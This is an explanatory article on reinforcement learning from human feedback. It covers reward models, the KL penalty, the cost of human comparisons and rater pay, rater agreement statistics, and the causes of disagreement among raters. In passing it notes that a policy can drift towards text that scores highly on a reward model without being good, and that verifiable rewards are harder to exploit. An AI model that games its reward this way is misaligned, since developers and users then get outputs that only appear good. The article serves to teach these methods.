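# The limits of human feedback as a training signal: cost, disagreement among raters and narrow rater pools

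## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it fluency and broad knowledge, but no particular tendency to produce the answer a person would want. Developers then ask people to compare some of its outputs, fit a second model to predict those people's choices, and train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. A rater is a person, paid or invited, who judges outputs. A comparison is one judgement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, and a rater pool is all the people whose judgements go into one training set.

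The method grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of such answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to express as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

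Training on human judgements is appealing partly because judging is easier than doing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF. Most people can pick the funnier of two jokes, though few can write a good one on demand.

### From two jokes to a score

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell better jokes. The developer starts with a model that has usually already been trained on example answers written by people. They give it the prompt "Tell me a joke about a dentist" and generate two replies, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer then adds one entry to the training set, containing the prompt and both replies, with A marked as preferred.

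That entry doesn't record how much better the winning joke was. Some rating screens let raters mark this, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. But according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The entry also doesn't show whether the winning joke was good, since it would look the same if both were dreadful.

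To get more comparisons from each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The comparisons from one ranking are far from independent, since they all come from one person looking at one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the model overfit in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt as a single unit.

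The next step is to fit the reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces one number. The link between its scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two jokes, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

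Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 75% of judgements favour A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If 60% favour A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

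The training data contain only individual wins and losses, not the 75% figure, so the reward model reaches the right gap between the scores by trial and correction. Its loss on each comparison is −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 when a rater picks A and 1.39 when a rater picks B, which averages 0.56 if three judgements in four go to A. A gap of 3 reduces the loss on A judgements to 0.05 but raises it to 3.05 on B judgements, for an average of 0.80. A gap of zero averages 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, and training moves the scores towards that gap.

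The same adjustments also change the scores of jokes that no rater has read, which is the reason for having a reward model. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, the reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time. Those raters agreed with one another at almost exactly that rate, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

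The formula is convenient but fits people imperfectly. As the gap between two outputs' scores grows, the predicted chance that a rater picks the worse one approaches zero, but real people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

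### From a score to a changed model

The language model, which practitioners call the policy at this stage, produces a joke, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring jokes become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts (31,000 in the InstructGPT work), and no human judges the new outputs.

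Unchecked, this would drive the policy towards whatever text earns the highest score, including text unlike anything the raters compared, where the score means very little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. This charge is the KL penalty, and the policy's training objective becomes

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the same output. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

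*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact best policy for this objective. Each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The table shows how often the best policy tells jokes A and B when the starting model tells them equally often and their scores differ by ln 3.

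| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

The same judgements, with three raters in four favouring A, can yield a model that produces B a quarter of the time or one that almost never produces it, depending on the β the developer chooses. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the value in open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that setting, the ideal odds in this example would exceed three billion to one in favour of A, though a training run of limited length may not come close to that.

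Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It works backwards from the best policy's probabilities to the scores behind them, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, so the Bradley-Terry formula can use those probabilities in place of scores. Training then raises the winning joke's probability relative to the losing joke's, measured against the starting model. Both methods use the same comparisons, including any flaws in them.

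### How much raters agree, and what agreement leaves open

The obvious way to check a set of comparisons is to measure agreement between raters, which is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same judgement on seeing the same item, or an equivalent one, a second time. The raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as quite high, though raters choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

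Kappa coefficients correct for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a two-way choice with 73% raw agreement and 50% chance agreement, κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Raters would get this score if they always agreed on 46% of the comparisons and tossed coins on the other 54%, matching on half of those.

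Cohen's kappa, the most common version, works out chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. If the two jokes appear in random order and raters have no habit of picking the first, chance agreement is 50% and the calculation above holds. Chance agreement is higher when raters give one answer much more often than the other. If two raters each mark 90% of outputs as harmless, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

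Cohen's kappa also compares only two raters, while a rater pool may hold dozens, each of whom rates a different part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. The article *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. On a five-point funniness scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

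Agreement coefficients do not show why raters disagree. Suppose raters agree 73% of the time on which of two jokes is funnier. Perhaps one joke really is better, and each rater picks it 84% of the time and makes a mistake otherwise. Or perhaps 84% of people prefer one kind of joke, 16% prefer another, and nobody has made a mistake. Either explanation would produce 73% agreement. The mistakes in the first case are random errors, which differ from rater to rater and cancel out as judgements accumulate. The second case has no such errors to cancel, because the raters' tastes really do differ.

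A bias that many raters share is harder to see than random error because it *raises* agreement. If each rater independently picks the better joke 70% of the time, random errors mostly cancel out and the majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time. But if 70% of raters pick the longer joke merely because it is longer, and the shorter one is better, the majority of 11 is wrong 92% of the time, and hiring more raters makes that mistake more likely. One drawback of Krippendorff's alpha, according to Geijer and colleagues, is that it does not separate systematic bias from random effects.

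### What the pipeline takes for granted

Each step from the click to the changed model relies on assumptions about what the click means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three: that each rater has a preference about the output, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling raters' answers recovers the truth when they disagree.

The joke example casts some doubt on all of them. A rater who finds neither dentist joke funny still has to click something, and that click is recorded in the training set like any other. A rater who does have a preference may take "better" to mean cleverer, while the next takes it to mean less likely to offend. If the raters have different senses of humour, there may be no single right answer to recover by pooling their judgements, yet the reward model still fits one set of scores to all of them.

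Even one person's preferences may not fit on a single scale. If someone prefers joke A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices. In his course, Lambert traces the use of one score to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that preferences reduce to a single number if they obey certain axioms. He argues that essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF.

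That seems a little too sweeping as a guide to practice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise current methods, grant that the assumptions are a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and pooling their answers works. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly those where one output is clearly better. They also accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference that is fair to train on. But they worry that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference, or from someone reacting to the wording or to which output came first. The Bradley-Terry formula would assign a gap of 1.10 in every case.

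### Where human judgements remain in use

By 2026, comparisons by human raters are one of several training signals. For tasks with a checkable answer, developers can use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. The check replaces the reward model, and the rest of the reinforcement learning loop stays the same. Checks can also produce comparisons without a rater. If a reply must be all in lowercase, for example, a few lines of code can choose between two replies, and the label is free. Lambert reserves preferences for questions that have no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

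The KL penalty, like the reward model, has become less common. Lambert writes in the textbook's chapter on regularisation that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, but the 2026 training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 drop it. One reason is that it is much harder to get high scores for bad outputs from a verifiable reward than from a reward model.

The main alternative to human raters on questions of taste and tone is AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgements. Whether a model's judgement can stand in for a person's is disputed, but it is easier to obtain, and many teams new to RLHF use no human data. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and chat products sometimes show users two replies and ask which is better. Arena, a company that runs public head-to-head votes between models, reached annualised revenue of about $100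 million in 2026, within some eight months of starting to sell such evaluations to businesses. Lambert writes that only the companies training the latest models know how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other models. As of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

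## What does human feedback cost, and what do developers give up to afford it?

Developers rarely disclose what they pay for human judgements, but job adverts, news reports and textbooks give a rough idea. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of a single human comparison at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgement from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 30,000 comparisons would cost between $30,000 and $300,000 from people and under $300 from a model.

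The cost gap between human and AI feedback has probably widened. A blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, takes a figure of $0.67 per human comparison from a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, and puts the cost of AI feedback at about an eleventh of that. Lambert's figures imply that human feedback costs at least 100 times as much as AI feedback. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they don't measure a trend. But a widening gap makes sense, because wages stay roughly constant while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

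### What raters earn

Hourly pay depends mostly on what a rater knows. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed-matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). General raters earn far less. In November 2025 Mercor, which recruits raters for AI developers, ended a Meta project that paid $21 an hour and offered the contractors another at $16, according to Ngo's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025). Business Insider reported that part of the Meta work was ranking the outputs of different models.

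Between those extremes, the median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour, across 3,262 rates that the job board AITraining.jobs collected in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. But rates for the same kind of work can vary widely between platforms. For legal, medical and financial work open to US residents, one platform advertised a median of $300 an hour and another $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

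Advertised rates also overstate what many raters earn. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Only 30% were paid for time spent waiting for tasks, and about a quarter waited more than eight hours a week. Someone paid for 29 hours at the median wage who also waits eight unpaid hours earns under $12 an hour overall. A union survey may attract people with grievances, but Mercor's own figures also suggest irregular work. In October 2025 it said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, or roughly $50 each per day.

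### What developers spend

No good statistics exist on total spending, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge. It relays rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, most of it spent by about five companies. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a Time magazine investigation that put spending at about $1 billion a year for each major developer. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, internal OpenAI documents gave a lower figure of $500 million for one year's training data of all kinds.

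These figures differ by a factor of about four per company, and they probably don't count the same things. None of them gives the cost of comparisons alone. Experts also write problems, model answers and tests, so comparisons must cost less than these totals, but outsiders can't work out how much less.

### Why a comparison costs so much

Much of the price of human feedback is pay for the time raters spend reading. In the early robot experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to judge the video clips, which is about two cents of pay at $16 an hour. Two 500-word replies take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, which costs $1.07 at the same wage, before the recruiting company adds its margin. The same four minutes cost $3.33 at $50 an hour and nearly $27 at $400.

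Many current tasks also require more than a click. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described contractors for OpenAI working through real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. Their instructions are to weigh the user's intent, the accuracy of the help and the style of the writing.

Quality control raises the cost of feedback. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches used to calibrate the instructions and the raters. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. If a quarter of the comparisons in such an order are unusable, each usable one costs a third more than the contract price per comparison.

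Feedback data also become outdated, because every round of training changes the model's outputs. Developers therefore want comparisons of outputs from the current model or a closely related one, which practitioners call on-policy data, and have to keep buying new ones. Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Timing makes this worse because vendors book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team whose model is late can't simply postpone, so it may pay for comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

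### Thirty thousand judgements, three ways

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between collecting judgements on more items and collecting more judgements per item. Suppose the budget covers 30,000 judgements, and each rater independently picks the better output 84% of the time, which produces the 73% agreement in the earlier joke example. The table compares three ways to divide the judgements, where the label is the majority's choice and ties are broken at random.

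| Design | Labels that are correct | Number of correct labels | Chance that an evenly split item looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 items, 1 rater each | 84% | 25,200 | 100% |
| 10,000 items, 3 raters each | 93% | 9,310 | 25% |
| 3,000 items, 10 raters each | 99% | 2,980 | 0.2% |

If the disagreement is all random error, there is a strong case for using one rater per item. This yields by far the largest number of correct labels, and the reward model can average out mistakes across similar items, much as a vote among several raters would on a single item. But the developer can't see disagreement on any particular item, so a joke that everyone likes can look the same in the data as one that only half the public likes.

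Three raters per item give a good estimate of the overall agreement rate. Surprisingly, in a two-way choice their votes reveal nothing more than that about how disagreement is spread across items. A unanimous trio contains three agreeing pairs out of three, and a 2–1 split contains one out of three, so

agreement rate = (1 + 2 × share of unanimous trios) / 3

and either number fixes the other. Imagine one dataset in which every item splits raters 84 to 16, and another in which everyone agrees on 46% of items and tosses a coin on the rest. Both have 73% agreement and about 60% unanimous trios. A developer might want to treat them very differently, since the coin-toss items carry no usable preference, but three votes per item can't tell the datasets apart.

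Ten votes per item can distinguish the two datasets. All ten raters would agree on about 17% of items in the dataset of 84–16 splits, and on about 46% in the dataset with coin tosses. But even ten votes give only a rough estimate for a single item. A 5–5 split is compatible with anything from about 24% to 76% of the wider population preferring output A. And with only 3,000 items, the reward model is trained on a tenth as many prompts, so it has to extrapolate to more of what users will ask.

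As in the joke example, no number of votes on one item can separate mistakes from differences in taste. Mistakes scatter across raters, while people with a minority taste consistently dissent in the same direction. To tell the two apart, the developer has to record who made each judgement and either give the same people enough items of the same kind or show some items to the same rater twice. Rater records are useful even with one rater per item. If the developer assigns items at random, the records will show when a rater picks the longer output far more often than colleagues do. None of these designs reveals a bias that all raters share.

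The developer could also mix the designs. Giving 24,000 items one rater each and another 600 items ten raters each uses the same 30,000 judgements. This keeps most of the coverage, and 600 items are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about two percentage points. For a general-purpose reward model, this mix seems better to me than any single design, though it gives little information about which of the 24,000 items with one rater would divide raters.

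### What studies of the trade-off have found

Published work on splitting a budget mostly concerns other labelling tasks, and the best split depends on what the labels are for. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few votes forecast the judgements of a whole panel, using three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. In the IEMOCAP collection, the first extra vote on an item cut the log loss, the same measure used to train reward models, by 0.583, and the next cut it by 0.221. The second gain was between 32% and 38% of the first in all three collections. In simulations with fixed budgets, spreading votes across items beat concentrating them in all 15 cases, 14 of them statistically significant. This supports labelling more items with fewer votes each, though the paper presents the result as specific to its datasets and procedures.

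Covering many items with few raters each is less attractive when the aim is to learn whether one model beats another. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters such a test needs when the calculation accounts for each person's habits across items. Accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 under one measure on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. The required budget also rose. A strict rater is strict on every item, so 100 more judgements from that person add less information than 100 from new people. Even 20 raters per item is far more than developers could afford for every training comparison, but these numbers apply to evaluation, which can use far fewer items.

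Extra raters also help less when they belong to groups with different conventions. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated 2 to 18 raters marking up images and found that agreement scores improved little beyond six to eight raters. When the simulation divided raters into sizeable groups with different conventions, such as three against three, the scores fell even when there were more raters in total. This gives developers who want one clean label a reason to stop adding raters, but those who want to identify the groups have a reason to recruit enough raters to represent each one.

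*Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many judgements per item but warns that requiring this could shut out research groups with little funding. It suggests first analysing existing datasets to find the kinds of items on which raters' characteristics matter, then collecting the extra judgements for those items.

### Mixing cheap and expensive judgements

AI feedback adds another way to stretch the budget. A developer can have a model judge everything and pay people to check a random fraction. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out the best fraction for estimating an average, such as how often one model's outputs beat another's. The answer depends on the two prices and on how far the AI's ratings stray from the human ones. If the developer takes the AI's average and corrects it by the average gap on the checked items, the best fraction is

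p = √[(AI price / human price) × E / (V − E)]

where E is the average squared difference between the AI and human ratings, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If the result exceeds 1, or E is at least as large as V, people should rate everything.

Suppose two models are evenly matched. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, V is 0.25. Suppose also that each comparison costs one cent for an AI to judge and $1 for a person, and that the two agree 87.5% of the time, so E is 0.125. People should then check 10% of the items, which gives an estimate with about 40% less variance than spending the same money on human ratings alone. But if the AI and the person agree only 73% of the time, as often as two InstructGPT raters agreed with each other, E is 0.27 and this method saves nothing, however cheap the AI is. The saving is smallest on contested questions, where developers most need human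 ratings.

Developers can mix human and AI labels more loosely in training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a comparatively small set of human-checked comparisons to guide AI labelling and filtering of a much larger pool. They kept 26 million comparisons. Having people judge them all would have cost at least $26 million at Lambert's price. This price comparison doesn't show whether the AI's labels are as good as a person's.

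### Haste and borrowed judgements

Pressure to keep costs down can make raters' judgements worse. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These are workers' own reports about many kinds of data work, so they don't show how many comparisons went wrong. But a rater who has two minutes to read text that takes four has to skim, and length, formatting and the opening lines are the easiest things to judge when skimming.

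Some raters hand the work to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that companies supplying OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for this. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, many had been caught. Another admitted doing it and said they felt no joy in the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts show that the problem exists on OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, but not how common it is.

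Raters' use of AI is difficult to catch. Under the internal guidance, reviewers look for an overall pattern of warning signs, including repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. They may not use AI detection tools, which are considered unreliable under the same guidance. Most of the warning signs appear in written critiques, so reviewers have no wording to check when a rater only chooses A or B.

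Agreement between raters may even rise when some of them use a chatbot to do the work. Suppose honest raters agree 73% of the time, and 30% of the pool starts pasting every comparison into the same chatbot. Assume the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same comparison and agrees with honest raters as often as they agree with one another. In 9% of randomly chosen pairs, both raters use the chatbot and therefore always agree, which raises overall agreement to about 75%. If the same 30% clicked at random instead, agreement would fall to 61%. A developer who monitors agreement would notice the random clicking but might reward the chatbot users, paying a dollar or more for judgements that a chatbot produces for less than a cent.

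A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

The line between human and AI judgement is not always clear, even when everyone follows the rules. Liu and colleagues let their raters consult search engines and leading AI models, and required them to check code by having a model run it. They banned full reliance on AI and held the rater responsible for the final decision, and they still call the result human annotation. That seems reasonable for checking a fact or a program, but it would be harder to defend for deciding which joke is funnier, because there the developer is paying for the rater's own reaction.

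### What developers keep private

Outsiders can't easily check how much of this affects the leading models. Many companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and the default terms of vendors' contracts often forbid buyers to release what they make with the data. The contract raters who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. Lambert also recounts cases in which data vendors listed companies they had never worked with as customers, so customer lists are unreliable too.

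The missing details include the price per comparison, how many raters judge each item, how often they agree and how many judgements the developer discards. Some human preference data are public, but no open model comes with a complete set. The largest recent public collections come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

Open developers have therefore tended to reuse the same models and data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

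## How consistent are raters with one another and with themselves?

Two raters who compare the same pair of outputs typically agree a little over 70% of the time. That figure has hardly changed since 2020, although the outputs have grown from short summaries to long research reports. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contractors agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, and the project's researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT study (2022), the main group of raters agreed at almost the same rate, while a second group recruited without a screening test agreed more often, at 77.3%.

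Later studies used harder material and more specialised raters. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts judged documents from their own occupations, averaging over an hour per comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree chose between research reports.

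Other papers studied everyday chat replies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the MultiPref dataset, in which four raters judged each of 10,000 pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three to five judgements per pair. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) asked 33 students on a computer science course to judge 720 pairs. The table also includes *TaP* (2025), *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which measured human agreement as part of work on AI judges.

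| Year | Source | What raters compared | Raters | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summaries | Contractors | 72% | – |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Replies to instructions | About 40 contractors | 72.6% | – |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Chat replies (MultiPref) | 4 per pair | – | 0.27 (weighted kappa) |
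| 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Chat replies (HelpSteer2) | 3–5 per pair | – | 0.49 (weighted kappa) |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chat replies | 33 students, 2 per pair | 59% | 0.40 (weighted kappa) |
| 2025 | *TaP* | Chat replies, 300 pairs | Several | Nearly 80% | – |
| 2025 | *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts in each occupation | 71% | – |
| 2026 | Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 16 experts, at least 3 per pair | 71.4% | 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa) |
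| 2026 | *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | AI answers | Panels | 72.1% | 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| 2026 | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | AI answers, 120 pairs | 5 per pair | – | 0.47 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

Fleiss' kappa extends the ordinary kappa to more than two raters. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and Krippendorff's alpha can do the same. The coefficients in the last column therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

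The raw rates are similar partly because researchers choose which pairs to compare. In the 2020 summary project, the researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which set a weak model's summary against one written by a person, but only about 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same model. Lv and colleagues discarded reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question, because pairs with an obvious winner are of little use for training. An expert who agrees with colleagues on 71% of such close pairs may be a more reliable judge than a contractor with 73% agreement on easier ones.

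Agreement also varies by subject. The experts' kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for reports on the arts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers comparing stories agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

Discussion can raise agreement a great deal. After the OpenAI researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95% of them. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether they caught one another's mistakes or some of them deferred to a confident colleague.

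### How rating rules change the figures

Dsouza and Kovatchev's 59% is much lower than the other rates, probably partly because their students could also answer that they had no preference. Two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and opposite answers on 19%. On the remaining 22%, one student had a preference and the other had none. If the undecided students had been made to choose at random, agreement would have been at most 70%, close to most of the other raw rates in the table. Likewise, 63% of the disagreements in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* were between a tie and a definite choice.

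Developers can also produce high agreement by discarding the judgements that disagree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa among the raters was initially 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements on each pair of responses and dropped any pair on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878.

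If five raters tossed coins to choose between A and B, at least three votes would match, so keeping the three most similar votes would give perfect agreement every time. The HelpSteer2 raters had six options, and sometimes only three people judged a pair, so the filter raised measured agreement by less. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters, after the same kind of filtering of votes and pairs. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but we can't tell from the kappa how much each contributed. The filter may still be a sensible way to get clean training labels.

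Correcting individual judgements can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), raters scored single replies and at least two people reviewed each score. Agreement on helpfulness (kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

### Scores and comparisons

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they assume people make them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same students also score each reply from 1 to 5. The preferences implied by the scores gave a kappa of 0.38, against 0.40 for direct comparisons. Comparisons therefore had no real advantage, at least among these students, whom the researchers had deliberately given no definition of quality.

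Asking raters to compare two replies removes one source of disagreement, because a harsh rater scores everything lower but harshness doesn't affect which reply the rater prefers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, studied 15 people who had scored summaries for OpenAI on seven-point scales. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values were low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and one often gave scores in the middle of the scale.

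Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a statistical model that estimates each summary's quality and each rater's scoring habits together. The language model T5 ranked first in the raw averages. After the correction for raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Each rater's habits were stable enough to estimate, so the disagreement they caused was not random error.

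### What raters disagree about

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues searched MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 scores for pairs on which raters preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

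The researchers read a sample of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories and four classes. The percentages below are shares of the disagreements. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Two valid readings of the prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
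| Response style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
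| Refusals | Safety | One reply rejects physical punishment of pets and the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One reply says a garbled sum has no answer and the other attempts it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
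| Errors | False or broken output | A reply on number theory recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the table gives only a range for the larger classes. Style played a part in at least 38% of MultiPref's disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2's. Refusals accounted for 20% to 45% in MultiPref but no more than 8% in HelpSteer2. One likely reason is that MultiPref includes prompts from a collection Anthropic built to train models to be harmless, so its raters saw more requests that a model might refuse.

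Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. Their examples make this plausible. A rater who wants a quick answer about a necklace and one who wants a full discussion can both judge carefully and still choose different replies.

But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, which is weaker evidence than asking the raters or testing whether they would make the same choice again. Most pairs of replies differ somewhat in length, even when the real cause of a disagreement is a careless click. It would help to know how often the same features appear in pairs on which everyone agreed. The three researchers who applied the categories to 50 new pairs from each dataset also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

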